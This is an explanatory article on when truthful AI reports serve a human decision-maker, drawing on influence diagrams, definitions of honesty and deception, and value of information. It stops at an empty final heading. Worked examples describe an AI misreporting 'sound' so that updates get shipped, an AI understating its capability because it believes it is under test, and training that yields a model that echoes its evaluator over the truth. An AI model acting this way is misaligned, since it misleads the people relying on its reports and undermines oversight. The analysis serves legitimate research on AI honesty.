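# When a human does best if an AI reports truthfully: independence conditions and truthful policies

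## The situation: an AI reports and a human acts

An AI system that answers a person's questions often has information that the person lacks. It may have read a whole test log or a patient's full record, while the person sees only the answer. The person then makes a decision and is affected by the result. Game theorists have long studied such situations as signalling games, in which one player knows something and sends a signal, and another sees the signal and acts. AI safety researchers study the case where the sender is an AI system. They ask under what conditions the person does best, on average, if the AI reports truthfully, and whether an AI with its own objective would ever settle on reporting truthfully.

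Better information allows better choices, so a truthful report generally serves the person who has to act. Whether it always does depends on assumptions about what a report can do and what else the AI knows. These assumptions are hard to see in ordinary language, but a little notation and a certain kind of graph make them explicit.

### The variables and the graph

Suppose an engineer must either ship a software update or hold it back. An AI has read the complete test logs, which the engineer has no time to read, and reports that the update is "sound" or "faulty". Six symbols can describe this case and others like it.

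| Letter | Meaning | In the invented example |
|---|---|---|
| X | the AI's data | the complete test logs |
| V | the quantity the AI reports on | whether the update is faulty |
| O | the human's own information | nothing beyond the usual rate of faults |
| R | the AI's report | "sound" or "faulty" |
| A | the human's act | ship or hold |
| U | the human's utility | what the engineer gains or loses |

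Unless stated otherwise, V is a function of X, so the AI's data determine the answer. Anyone with the logs and enough time could work out whether the update is faulty. This assumption favors the AI, because real data often leave some doubt, and a report of the AI's best guess can then be false.

An influence diagram is a graph of such a situation. Influence diagrams date from the mid-1970s. According to *Influence Diagram Retrospective* (Howard and Matheson, 2005), they replaced awkward work on decision trees by showing the order of decisions and the information behind them in a single picture. Round nodes stand for chance variables, square nodes for decisions and diamonds for utilities. An arrow into a chance variable or a utility means that its value depends on the node at the arrow's tail. An arrow into a decision means that the decider observes the value of the node at the tail before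 choosing.

For the engineer and the AI, X, V and O are round, R and A are square, and U is a diamond. X has an arrow to V, because the data determine V, and an arrow to R, because the AI sees its data before it reports. R and O each have an arrow to A, because the engineer sees both the report and their own information. V and A have arrows to U, because the payoff depends on the state of the update and on what the engineer does with it. In many cases O needs more arrows. If the engineer has skimmed part of the same logs, their information depends on X, and U may also depend directly on O.

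The graph has no arrow from X or V to A, because the human sees neither. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) draws the standard job-market story the same way. A firm's hiring system can observe whether an applicant went to university but not whether the applicant works hard, so there is no arrow from temperament to the hiring decision. The basic graph also lacks two other arrows, and it matters a great deal whether a real case would need them. It would need one directly from R to U if the report itself helped or hurt the human regardless of what the human did, and one directly from X to U if something in the logs besides the fault affected the payoff.

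Influence diagrams originally had one decision-maker. *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* (Koller and Milch, 2001) extended them to several players, each with their own decisions and utilities. In its opening example, Alice wants an ocean view from a patio she may build, and she is considering poisoning a tree in Bob's yard that blocks it. Bob can't see whether Alice has poisoned the tree, but he can see whether it looks sick, and he may call a tree doctor. When Alice decides whether to build the patio, she knows whether the doctor came but not how the tree is doing. The arrows into each decision show what the player knows when making it. Koller and Milch wanted this representation mainly for computation, because with many players a tree of all possible sequences of moves can grow exponentially while the diagram stays small.

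Earlier users of influence diagrams wanted help making decisions, but AI safety researchers adopted the diagrams to predict what a machine-learning system will do once developers have trained it on an objective. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) required every arrow to stand for a causal relation. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) used such diagrams to make these predictions for a single decision. One of its cases is a recommender system that might learn to polarise its users because polarised users click more predictably. *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) extended the analysis to several agents and defined when one agent has an incentive to deceive another. It also proved that an agent who acts on a signal does best when the signal is truthful, if the signal affects that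 agent's utility only through the action.

### Open and blocked paths

The phrase "only through" in that theorem states a conditional independence. Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, once you know the third, learning one of them tells you nothing more about the other. This is easy to check from the graph. A path is any sequence of arrows connecting two variables, regardless of which way the arrows point. What you know can block a path or open it. The junctions along a path are of three kinds.

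- In a chain, one thing leads to a second and the second to a third, and knowing the middle one blocks the path. Rain wets the road and a wet road makes cars skid; to a driver who knows that the road is wet, news of the rain adds nothing about skidding.
- In a fork, one cause has two effects, and knowing the cause blocks the path. A power cut stops both the lift and the kettle; to someone who knows about the power cut, the dead lift is no further evidence about the kettle.
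- In a collider, two causes share one effect, and the path is blocked until someone learns the effect. A flat battery and an empty tank have nothing to do with each other, but once the car has failed to start, a full tank points to the battery.

Most people find colliders, the common effects of two causes, surprising. *d-Separation Without Tears* (Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice, 2000) explains that once the common effect is known, finding one cause can explain away the other, making it less likely. Learning something further downstream of the common effect also opens the path between the causes.

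If what someone knows blocks every path between two variables in the graph, the two are conditionally independent whatever the model's exact probabilities. If a path is open, Hammond and colleagues state that the variables are dependent under at least one set of probabilities that fits the graph, but not necessarily under all of them. Showing that they are dependent in a particular model therefore requires its probabilities as well as the graph.

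Three routes lead from the report to the engineer's utility. The first is the chain R → A → U, in which the report influences the engineer's act and the act affects utility. Knowing A blocks it. The second is R ← X → V → U. A "faulty" report tends to go with bad outcomes from shipping because both trace back to the same logs, even if the report has no effect on anything. Knowing V blocks this route, but knowing A does not. The third passes through O, the engineer's own information. A is a collider on this route because the report and O both affect the act, so knowing A opens the route. Suppose the engineer ships after the AI has reported "faulty". An onlooker who sees both the act and the report can infer that the engineer probably had some reassuring information. An onlooker who sees only the report can't infer this through the third route.

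So knowing A blocks one route and can open another. In the basic graph, blocking every route between R and U requires knowing V, O and A. If we add an arrow from X to U, a route stays open even when all three are known, because the report may contain information about something in the logs that affects U and that V leaves out. An arrow from R to U would be worse still, because no variable lies between them that could be known to block that route.

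### Policies, best responses and equilibrium

The graph leaves open how either party behaves. That is the work of a policy, a rule, possibly random, that turns what a decider observes into a choice. The AI's reporting policy gives the probability π(r | x) of each report r for each possible body of data x. The human's policy gives the probability σ(a | r, o) of each act a for each report and each piece of information o of their own. With both policies in place every probability in the graph is fixed, and the human's expected utility is the average of U over everything that can happen:

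E[U] = Σ P(x, o) · π(r | x) · σ(a | r, o) · u(x, o, r, a)

The sum runs over all values of x, o, r and a, and u(x, o, r, a) is the human's average utility for those values. There is no separate term for V because x determines V.

In this invented example, the update is faulty with probability 0.3. The engineer's payoff is 10 for shipping a sound update, −20 for shipping a faulty one, and 0 for holding. If the engineer believes the update is faulty with probability p, the expected payoff from shipping is 10(1 − p) − 20p = 10 − 30p, which is positive when p is below one third. With no information, p is 0.3, just below one third, so the engineer ships and expects a payoff of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1.

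Suppose the AI reports "sound" exactly when the update is sound, and the engineer knows it does. The engineer ships the sound updates and holds the faulty ones, and expects 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. If instead the AI says "sound" whatever the logs contain, the word carries no information. The probability of a fault is still 0.3 after the engineer has heard it, so the engineer ships and expects 1, as before. (A trusting engineer who took each "sound" at its word would also ship, would expect 10 every time, and would average 1.)

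In each of these cases, the engineer who knows the AI's policy plays a best response, which is a policy that gives the highest expected utility given the others' policies. To find it, the engineer takes each possible report, works out how likely a fault is given that report and the AI's policy, and picks the better act. The meaning of a report therefore depends on the AI's policy. When the AI reports "sound", the probability of a fault falls to zero under the truthful policy and stays at 0.3 under the constant one.

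The AI has its own expected utility and its own best responses, and each side's best policy can depend on the other's. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) notes that a situation with several agents therefore needs an equilibrium concept, while one with a single agent needs only an optimum. The usual concept is the Nash equilibrium, a set of policies that are best responses to each other, so no agent can gain by changing only its own. When each side decides once and has finitely many options, at least one Nash equilibrium exists, though it may involve random choices and the AI need not report truthfully in it.

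### Three questions that are easy to run together

People often confuse three questions that can have different answers: whether truthful reporting is best for the human, whether it is best for the AI, and whether the human can tell if the AI is reporting truthfully.

Whether truthful reporting is best for the human depends only on the human's utility, not on the AI's goals or whether the AI would choose to report truthfully. To compare reporting policies, we calculate the human's expected utility under each one, assuming the human responds to it as well as possible. The engineer's expected utility is 7 if the AI reports truthfully and 1 if it always reports "sound".

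Whether truthful reporting is best for the AI depends on the AI's utility, which the example has not yet specified. If the AI receives 1 whenever the engineer ships and 0 otherwise, and the engineer acts on its reports, then the AI receives 0.7 on average by reporting truthfully and 1 by always reporting "sound". Truthful reporting and following the reports are therefore not an equilibrium. Always reporting "sound" and always shipping are an equilibrium, because the AI already receives the most it can and an engineer who learns nothing from the reports does best by shipping. The engineer then receives 1 on average. If the AI shared the engineer's payoffs, truthful reporting and following the reports would be an equilibrium, since 7 is the most that anyone could get on average from these updates.

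Whether the human can tell depends on what they know about the AI's policy, and in calculating the average of 7, we assumed they had that knowledge. An engineer who believes the reports are random noise will ignore them and ship everything, averaging 1 rather than 7 even if every report is true.

Equilibrium analysis assumes that the players already have this knowledge. Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward (2025) point out in *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* that multi-agent influence diagrams assume all players share correct beliefs about the game and about one another's beliefs. To show what can happen without this assumption, they use a game in which an AI reports its own capability to a human, who decides whether to deploy it. The capability is high with probability 0.1 and low with probability 0.9. The human can see the true capability and is testing whether the AI is truthful.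 The human's payoff is 1 for deploying a truthful AI, −5 for deploying an untruthful one, and 0 for not deploying. The AI gains from being deployed. In one equilibrium of this game, the AI reports truthfully and the human deploys it only if it does.

The AI, however, believes that it is being tested for dangerous capabilities, and that the human cannot see its capability and wants to deploy only weak systems. In that imagined game, always reporting "low" is part of an equilibrium, because a human who heard "low" every time would still expect 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 from deploying, which is more than the 0 from not deploying. So in the real game a highly capable AI reports "low", and the human sees the mismatch and does not deploy the AI. Both acted sensibly given what they believed, but the result is not an equilibrium of either game.

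That human could check the report. People usually ask an AI about things they can't check, so their confidence in its policy has to come from somewhere else, such as how developers trained it. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, examine what such training can achieve, using a case close to the invented one. Developers train an AI to say whether pieces of code are correct, using a human engineer's verdicts as feedback, and every verdict in the training data is right. At least two policies then get a perfect score in training. The AI could report whether the code is correct, or it could report what the engineer would say about the code. The two policies give different answers only on code whose faults are too subtle for the engineer to catch, which is where the engineer most needs help.

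Friedl and colleagues prove that this ambiguity does not go away with better feedback. Suppose the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some in conditions that training left out. If several AIs would perform optimally in training and the training method does not favour any particular one of them, it may produce one that gives the evaluator's answer instead of an honest answer, meaning the one the AI itself thinks most probable. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the AI can learn to predict, every AI capable enough to perform optimally will reproduce them. The result covers methods that judge an AI by its behaviour alone and does not rule out methods that examine its internal workings. Friedl and colleagues suggest interpretability research, which tries to understand those workings, as a possible source of better feedback.

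## What counts as a truthful policy

An AI that reports "sound" exactly when the update is sound is truthful in every ordinary sense. Its statements are true, it believes them, and the engineer who hears them acts correctly. These properties usually occur together, but an AI can have some of them without the others, so a theorem about truthful AI may hold under one definition of truthfulness and fail under another.

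### True statements and honest answers

Under the simplest definition, an answer R is true if it equals the value of V. Friedl and colleagues require this of every answer a policy gives, so the probability that R differs from V must be zero. They call an AI itself truthful only if it would adopt such a policy under any change in its environment, such as a broken measuring instrument.

Whether an answer is honest depends instead on the AI's own model of the world, which may differ from the correct one. If P_AI stands for probability in that model, the answer v is honest given the data x when

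P_AI(V = v | X = x) ≥ P_AI(V = v′ | X = x) for every v′

Friedl and colleagues illustrate the difference with football referees who must call offside. One referee trusts linesmen who are right 99% of the time. When they make a mistake and the referee repeats it, the call is honest but false. Another referee has perfect linesmen but wrongly believes they were bribed, and so makes an honest but false call by overruling a correct report. The first referee lacked information and nobody in that position could have done better, while the second had all the information needed but a bad model of where it came from.

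Friedl and colleagues recognise that a question could ask for the AI's probabilities and not just its best guess, but they focus on flat assertions because language models mostly answer that way. The difference matters when a decision depends on how sure the AI is. Suppose the AI thinks an update is faulty with probability 0.4, so its honest answer is "sound". An engineer who knew the probability would expect a payoff of 10 − 30 × 0.4 = −2 from shipping the update, and would hold it back.

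Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026), in *Honesty and Its Limits*, would not call that answer fully honest. In one of their examples, Norma believes, based on a weather report, that it won't rain. Bob asks her whether it will because he is planning a hike that would be dangerous in the rain. Norma knows that she is sometimes wrong and that Bob would not want to risk his safety on evidence like hers. Nejati-Mehr et al. argue that she should not tell him flatly that it will stay dry, although she could if he were only deciding whether to take an umbrella.

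Defining honesty as saying what one believes also leaves a loophole. Ward and colleagues mention that a system could manipulate its own beliefs and then report them honestly. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues imagine a detective who wants to infiltrate a flat-earth society that uses a lie detector. The detective takes a pill that produces a temporary belief in a flat earth, passes the test, and learns the society's secrets. Everything the detective says at the meeting is sincere, but Nejati-Mehr and colleagues call the scheme as a whole dishonest. On their account, an act is honest towards someone to the extent that it gives that person good reason to trust the agent to cooperate with them. Requiring statements to be true closes the loophole more directly, but an AI with poor data can't always meet that standard, although it can always give its best guess.

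### Acting as if the human had seen V

Ward and colleagues define a truthful policy by its effect on the human. They add an arrow from V to A in the situation's influence diagram, so that the human observes V before acting. Everything else stays the same, including the payoffs, the AI's reporting policy, and the human's access to the report and their own information. The added arrow requires no new probabilities, because A has none until the human chooses a policy. However, V must not depend on the human's decision, or the graph would contain a loop.

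They then compare the human's behavior with and without the arrow. Let A be the human's act in the original game and A^V the act in the altered one. A reporting policy π is truthful if, for every best response σ in the original game, there is some best response σ^V in the altered game for which

A(π, σ) = A^V(π, σ^V)

The two acts must be the same in every case that can occur, not just equally frequent. An engineer who held 30% of updates at random would hold as many as one who could see the faults, but most of the updates held at random would be sound. Ward and colleagues note that this equality is stricter than they need when the choice involves chance, because the same random rule can give different results on two occasions. Adding the source of randomness to the model as a variable solves this problem.

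A policy of reporting "sound" for every sound update and no others passes this test, because seeing V would not change what the engineer does. A policy of always reporting "sound" fails it, because an engineer who saw V would hold back the faulty updates.

With one human, utility gives an equivalent test. A policy is truthful exactly when seeing V after the report would not raise the human's average utility. If the human would act the same way after seeing V, seeing it gains them nothing. Conversely, if seeing V would gain them nothing, the act they choose after the report must already be a best act for every value of V that remains possible. Under the constant report, seeing V would raise the engineer's average utility from 1 to 7, so the policy fails the test by 6.

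This also means that with one human it makes no difference whether the definition covers every best response or just one. If one best response matches what an informed human would do, every other best response does too, because it is equally good for each possible value of V. With more players the wording matters. Ward and colleagues point out that a policy may then convey the truth under some of the other players' best responses but not others.

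### Where the definitions disagree

| Case | True statement? | Honest answer? | Truthful policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports are always inverted and the human knows it | No | No | Yes |
| The report is correct but the human can't understand it | Yes | Yes | No |
| The AI gives the same true but evasive reply either way | True, but about something else | Honest, but about something else | No |
| The AI reports confidently from data that are sometimes wrong | Not always | Yes | No |
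| The human would act the same way whatever V is | Depends on the report | Depends on the report | Yes, whatever the report |
| The AI shows the human a document it has not read | No statement | No statement | Yes |

Suppose the AI calls every sound update "faulty" and every faulty one "sound". An engineer who knows this ships when the AI reports "faulty" and averages 7, the same as with true statements. Every statement is false and the AI believes none of them, but the policy still counts as truthful. This depends on the engineer knowing the code. An engineer who took the reports literally would hold the sound updates, ship the faulty ones and average 0.3 × (−20) = −6. Many people who use an AI take its words literally, so for them it would make sense to require true statements as well.

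Ward and colleagues adapt an example in which an AI predicts whether a diamond is still in a vault. The AI is rewarded for precision, so it gives the location in coordinates that the human can't interpret. If the diamond is equally likely to be there or gone, the human guesses correctly only half the time from this report, but would always be right after seeing V.

The definition gives this result only if the human's limits are built into what the human observes. A best response assumes unlimited reasoning ability, so a human who saw coordinates that varied with the diamond's location could work out what they meant. Ward and colleagues therefore represent the precise prediction by a single label, which is the same whether or not the diamond is there.

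The AI's policy at the vault is not truthful, even though it doesn't fit a narrower notion, deception. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) uses "AI deception" for behavior that causes false beliefs and leads the receiver to act in ways that benefit the AI. The human at the vault has no information, but also no false belief, and the AI gets its reward whatever the human guesses.

Nejati-Mehr and colleagues illustrate evasive replies with a story from Coleman and Kay. John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week, and she replies that Valentino has been sick with mononucleosis for two weeks. This is true, but she had a date with him the night before. Friedl and colleagues' definitions apply to answers that name a value of the variable in question, so strictly speaking Mary has made a true and honest statement about a different variable, Valentino's health. Nejati-Mehr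 and colleagues consider her reply clearly dishonest.

Whether Mary's policy is truthful depends on what she would have said if she had not seen Valentino. If she would have said "no", anyone who knows her habits can infer from her evasion that she has seen him. If she would have mentioned his illness either way, John learns nothing about what he asked, and her policy is not truthful, provided that the answer would have affected what he did.

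**Wrong data.** Here we drop the assumption that the AI's data determine V. Suppose the test equipment gives the wrong result 1% of the time, as the linesmen did, and the AI reports whatever result is in the logs. Its answers are honest, but one in a hundred is false. In those cases the engineer ships a faulty update or holds a sound one, but would have done the opposite if they had seen V. The policy is therefore not truthful about V, and no other policy would be, because the AI can't convey information it doesn't have.

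The AI's policy is truthful about what the logs indicate, which is a different variable. Ward and colleagues suggest a similar notion of honesty, in which an AI must accurately signal its own observations. This seems the fairer standard for judging the AI, but it is less useful for predicting how well the engineer will do.

**Irrelevant questions.** If shipping a faulty update earned the engineer 2 instead of −20, the engineer would ship every update, with or without seeing V. Every reporting policy would then count as truthful, including one that produced only false statements.

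A truthful policy only has to convey what matters for the human's choice. If V distinguished between no fault, a minor fault and a severe fault, and the engineer held only for severe faults, the AI would only need to report "severe" or "not severe". The same reports would not be truthful for an engineer who also held for minor faults. A policy is truthful for every utility function only if its reports, together with the human's own information, determine V exactly. This stronger requirement is probably the relevant one for an AI that answers many people with different stakes.

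**Unread documents.** Ward and colleagues also describe an AI in a nuclear command system that can pass a secret intelligence report to a human or block it, but has not read it. V is whether the report predicts an incoming attack. If the AI passes the report on, the human sees V, so the policy is truthful even though the AI has stated nothing and has no evidence of its own about V. If the AI blocks it, the human must act on prior probabilities, and the policy is not truthful. Ward and colleagues note that a definition based on honesty would exclude such cases, since the AI does not observe the information it reveals or conceals.

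### When honest answers are true

Friedl and colleagues prove that honest answers are always true if the AI avoids both referees' problems. If V is guessable from the AI's data, then there is a level of capability above which the AI's best guess about V is always correct, and the policies that give only honest answers are exactly those that make only true statements.

"Guessable" here means that, for every set of data that can occur, one value of V is more probable than any other and is correct with probability one. Friedl and colleagues show that this is equivalent to the data determining V with probability one. The condition therefore holds in the original engineer example, where V is a function of X. It fails for the trusting referee, because linesmen who are right 99% of the time still leave some doubt.

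To meet the capability threshold, an AI must keep its regret below a set limit under a large family of changes to its environment. Regret is the expected utility the AI loses by not following the best available policy. The proof relies on *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), which showed that an agent with low regret under enough such changes must have learned an approximately correct causal model of its environment. The model becomes exact as the agent becomes optimal.

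The rest of the argument has three steps:

1. If regret is at most δ, the probabilities in the AI's causal model differ from the true ones by at most a constant times δ.
2. These errors accumulate along the chain of causes leading to V, but the probability that the AI assigns to each value of V given its data is still wrong by at most Cδ, for some constant C.
3. The correct value has a true probability of 1, so the AI assigns it at least 1 − Cδ. Once Cδ is below one half, the correct value has more than half the probability and must be the AI's best guess.

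If Cδ were 0.4, for example, the AI would give the correct value a probability of at least 0.6. The constant grows with the number of variables that influence V and the number of values they can take, so regret may need to be much lower in a complicated environment. The theorem shows that a threshold exists but does not estimate it for any actual system.

The result also assumes that the AI's model contains the same variables as the real environment and that the AI is not mistaken about what it observes. If nothing in the AI's model corresponded to "faulty", it would be unclear what an honest answer about faults could be, and Friedl and colleagues do not address that problem. The best policy must also differ between at least some versions of the environment, since otherwise the AI could perform well without learning how the environment works. Even under these assumptions, the theorem covers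 almost all environments rather than all of them.

The most restrictive assumption here is that the AI's answer can't influence the environment in any way that affects the AI's own utility. An AI graded directly on its answers can satisfy this, but one that benefits when the engineer ships does not, because its answer affects its utility through the engineer's action. Friedl and colleagues cite work by Ceriscioli and Mohan that partly extends the underlying result to such cases.

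Where the theorem applies, suppose the AI always states the value of V, and the human understands the statement and knows that the AI always does this. Then receiving the report is as good as seeing V, so the policy is truthful whatever the human's utility function. The human's understanding and knowledge are extra conditions that no level of AI capability guarantees.

### Lying, deception and damage

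Economists have faced similar problems of definition. Sobel's *Lying and Deception in Games* (2020) distinguishes between what a sender states, what the receiver comes to believe, and what the receiver gains or loses as a result.

Sobel defines a lie as a message whose accepted meaning excludes the actual state of the world. "The update is sound" is a lie if the sender knows the update is faulty, whether or not anyone believes the message. A message can be true without being the whole truth, as when a sender who knows the exact state mentions only a range that contains it.

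Deception concerns beliefs. A report r is deceptive in a given state if some other available report r′ would have left the receiver with beliefs closer to the truth. More precisely, the beliefs after r must be a mixture of the beliefs after r′ and some beliefs ρ that rule out the actual state:

P(· | r) = p · P(· | r′) + (1 − p) · ρ, with 0 ≤ p < 1

The receiver's beliefs after r′ must give the actual state positive probability. A report is damaging if another available report would have led the receiver to an act with higher utility in the actual state.

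Suppose the AI reports "sound" for every sound update and for one third of the faulty ones. Out of every 100 updates, 80 get the report "sound", and 10 of those are faulty. An engineer who knows the policy puts the probability of a fault after "sound" at one eighth, and ships. When the update is faulty, the report is a lie. It is also deceptive, because the engineer's beliefs are a mixture that puts weight one eighth on certainty of a fault, which the report "faulty" would have produced, and seven eighths on certainty that the update is sound. The report is damaging too, because the engineer gets −20 instead of 0. Still, the engineer's beliefs are correct on average, and shipping is the best response to "sound". The average payoff is 5, compared with 7 under a truthful policy.

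Lies do not have to deceive. If sellers always exaggerate and buyers discount their claims accordingly, the buyers' beliefs can be accurate. Sobel also proves a general version of the inverted-report example for cheap talk, where messages affect payoffs only through the receiver's response. Whenever the receiver's action varies in an equilibrium of such a game, another equilibrium has the same outcomes with a sender who lies.

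Deception is not always harmful either. Suppose the engineer earns 10 from shipping a sound update, 2 from shipping one with a minor fault, and −20 from shipping one with a severe fault. The actual fault is minor. One available report would lead the engineer to think that minor and severe faults are equally likely. Shipping would then have an expected payoff of −9, so the engineer would hold. Another report would lead the engineer to think there is a 50% chance that the update is sound, a 25% chance of a minor fault, and a 25% chance of a severe fault. This report is deceptive by Sobel's definition because it adds belief in a state other than the actual one. But it raises the expected payoff from shipping to 0.5, so the engineer ships and earns 2.

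Sobel identifies conditions that exclude such cases. Deception must do damage, whatever the receiver's utility function, if two things are true:

- The other report would have moved the receiver's beliefs straight towards certainty of the actual state, raising its probability and reducing all the others in proportion.
- No act that is a best response to the beliefs after the deceptive report is also a best response to the beliefs after the other report.

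With only two states, every deceptive report satisfies the condition on beliefs, so in the original engineer example deception harms the engineer whenever it changes their action. Sobel also proves a weaker result for receivers who have exactly one useful act in each state and gain nothing from any other act. If a report deceives such a receiver, some other report would have served them at least as well.

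Sobel, like Ward and colleagues, treats inverted reports as lies that neither deceive nor harm a receiver who knows the code. But Sobel compares a report with other reports the sender could have made, while Ward and colleagues compare the human's behavior with what it would be if the human saw V.

The difference is clearest when the AI always reports "sound" and the engineer would ignore any report. No report would change the engineer's beliefs, so Sobel finds no deception and no damage. The policy is still not truthful, and the engineer averages 6 less than if they saw V. An AI with unreliable data may also have no truthful policy, even though a sender with finitely many messages can always avoid deceiving in Sobel's sense.

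Sobel considered using the receiver's prior beliefs as the benchmark, but rejected this because it could classify a sender as deceptive whichever available message they sent. That is a good reason for deciding what a sender is responsible for. But the comparison with seeing V is more useful for measuring how much the human loses by relying on a report, because it counts the loss even if the AI could not have prevented it.

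## When the AI's data are worth anything to the human

The engineer's expected utility is 1 when they ship knowing only the usual rate of faults, and 7 when they can see whether each update is faulty. The difference, 6, is the value of information of V for the engineer's decision. In general, the value of a variable is the best expected utility a decision-maker can reach by observing it before acting, minus the best they can reach without observing it. No report can be worth more to the human than the AI's data, since a report can only pass on what the data contain. If the data have zero value, a human who responds well to reports has the same expected utility whether or not the AI reports truthfully.

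### Why free information can't hurt a lone decider

A decider who observes something can always ignore it and do what they would have done anyway, so observing can't lower their best attainable expected utility. I. J. Good published a short proof of this in 1967, which also shows where any gain comes from. In the engineer's case, the proof amounts to reading a small table in two ways.

| Act | Sound (probability 0.7) | Faulty (probability 0.3) | Average |
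|---|---|---|---|
| Ship | 10 | −20 | 1 |
| Hold | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without information, the engineer has to choose a whole row, and the better row averages 1. With information, they can choose the best entry in each column, 10 and 0, and these average 7. Choosing column by column can never give less than choosing one row. For any signal s and act a,

Σ P(s) · max over a of E[U | s, a] ≥ max over a of Σ P(s) · E[U | s, a]

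where both sums run over s. On the left the act can vary with the signal, while on the right one act must serve for every signal. The two sides are equal only if a single act is best after every signal that can occur. Information is therefore valuable exactly when it might lead the decider to do something better.

Torsell (2024) explains in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* that Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer. Ayer had asked why we should act on a probability based on more evidence if one based on less evidence is equally correct relative to that evidence. Others had found similar arguments before Good, including Frank Ramsey in an unpublished note, Janina Hosiasson in 1931 and Leonard Savage in 1954.

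The proof assumes that the information is free, and that the decider updates on it correctly and then picks the best act. Correct updating requires knowing how the signal arises. An engineer who takes inverted reports literally averages −6, which is worse than having no reports. Learning must also leave the value of each act unchanged. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, describes someone who would enjoy a crime novel more than a biography, unless they first found out who the villain is. They would be right to refuse a plot summary, even a free and accurate one. Information can also hurt when other people react to the decider having it.

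### Reports as garblings

An AI that writes a report from its data X makes no further observations of the world. Its report is therefore a garbling of X, so it may add noise or drop detail but can't add information about the world.

Blackwell's *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) studies such relations between "experiments", which are procedures whose results depend on an unknown state. It calls one experiment more informative than another if, in every decision problem, the first allows every pattern of expected losses that the second allows. This holds whenever someone could reproduce the second experiment's results by randomising on the results of the first, because a decider with the first experiment could do that randomising themselves. So no reporting policy can be worth more to the human than X itself, whatever the human's payoffs are.

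The converse is harder to prove. If one experiment is at least as good as another in every decision problem, the second must be a garbling of the first. Blackwell's 1951 paper proved this for two possible states and left the general case open. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) reports that Sherman and Stein then proved it for experiments with finitely many outcomes, and it removes that restriction.

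The converse implies that when neither of two reports is a garbling of the other, which one is better depends on the payoffs. Suppose one AI flags every faulty update and half of the sound ones, while another flags half of the faulty updates and none of the sound ones. With the payoffs in the table, the engineer averages 3.5 with the first AI and 4 with the second. If shipping a faulty update lost the engineer 40 instead of 20, the average would still be 3.5 with the first AI but only 1 with the second.

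*What You Earn from What You Learn* (2026) avoids this dependence on payoffs by taking the largest factor, over all possible payoffs, by which information could multiply the decider's expected payoff. For a buyer who can't tell a good used car from a lemon, a perfect inspection has a value of 2 on this measure. If payoffs can't be negative, this is because an informed buyer gains both from buying good cars and from declining lemons, while an uninformed buyer can always secure the larger of these two amounts, which is at least half the total. The engineer's rise from 1 to 7 exceeds this factor because one of the payoffs is negative.

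### The condition that makes the data worthless

So far the engineer has had no information of their own. When the human already has some, the AI's data are worthless to them if U is independent of X given O and A. For every act a and every x and o that can occur together, this means

E[U | x, o, a] = E[U | o, a]

Any act that is best given o is then best for every x, so the human has no reason to consider X. The equation must also hold for the acts the human would reject knowing only o, because one of them might be better for some x. When it holds, every report is worthless too, since a report is a garbling of X.

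In *A Graph-Theoretic Analysis of Information Value*, Poh and Horvitz (1996) prove this for a decider with no other information. They also prove that if knowing one variable makes a second irrelevant to utility, the first is worth at least as much as the second. In the engineer's graph, the logs affect the payoff only through V, so seeing V is worth as much as reading the complete logs. This is why a one-word report can be worth 6.

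Independence is sufficient but not necessary for the data to be worthless. For example, an engineer who would earn 2 even from a faulty update ships every update regardless of the logs. The logs therefore have no value to the engineer, even though they help predict the payoff.

### Checking the condition on a graph

Often nobody knows the exact probabilities, but the graph alone can sometimes settle the question. An observation is nonrequisite if the decision and the decider's other observations block every path from it to any utility that the decision can influence. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, give a procedure for checking this:

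1. Mark the decision and everything else the decider observes.
2. Follow the arrows forward from the decision to a utility.
3. Look for an open path from that utility back to the observation in question. If no utility reached in this way has one, the observation is nonrequisite.

In their example, a system recommends how many calories a person should eat. It sees a step count and an estimate of walking distance calculated from that count. The step count is useful because it reflects physical activity, which the system can't observe. The distance estimate is nonrequisite because the step count blocks its only path to the person's fitness.

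We apply the graphical test to the engineer by adding an arrow from X to A, as if the engineer could read the logs. The path X → V → U stays open when we know O and A, so the logs may be valuable. If the engineer's pay depended only on whether they followed the result of their own test, O and A would block every path from X to U, so the logs would be nonrequisite.

With several decisions, removing one nonrequisite arrow can make another nonrequisite, so the procedure removes them one at a time, in any order, until none is left. Nilsson and Lauritzen proved in 2000 that if the procedure removes an observation's arrow, the observation has zero value in every model that fits the graph. van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, proved that if the arrow remains and the observation is a chance variable, it has positive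 value in at least one model that fits the graph. Therefore, no test that uses only the graph could rule out more observations than this procedure does.

In the simplest such model, a matching game, X is a fair coin and the human gets 1 for calling it correctly and 0 otherwise. A human who sees the coin always gets 1, while one who doesn't gets 0.5 on average whatever they call, so the value of X is 0.5.

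Paths that run through a common effect of two causes need a different construction. Suppose two fair coins are flipped independently. The AI sees the first, which is X, and the human gets 1 for calling the second correctly. The human's own information O is whether the coins match. Neither X nor O alone helps the human predict the second coin, but together they determine it. X is therefore worth nothing to a human without O and 0.5 to a human with it. On the graph, O is a common effect of the two coins, so observing it opens the path between them. This is called the exclusive-or case, after the logical operation that compares two bits.

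The theorem guarantees only that the observation is valuable in some model, not necessarily in the model at hand. For example, if the engineer has a perfect test of their own, they already know V, so the logs are worth nothing to them. Yet the path X → V → U is still open on the graph, because O doesn't lie on it. We know that a nonrequisite observation has zero value, but we need the model's numbers to tell whether a requisite one has any.

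The theorem also assumes a single decision-maker. It applies to a human facing an AI with a fixed reporting policy, because the AI's report is then another chance variable. Van Merwijk and colleagues leave extending it to several agents for future work.

### When the decider forgets

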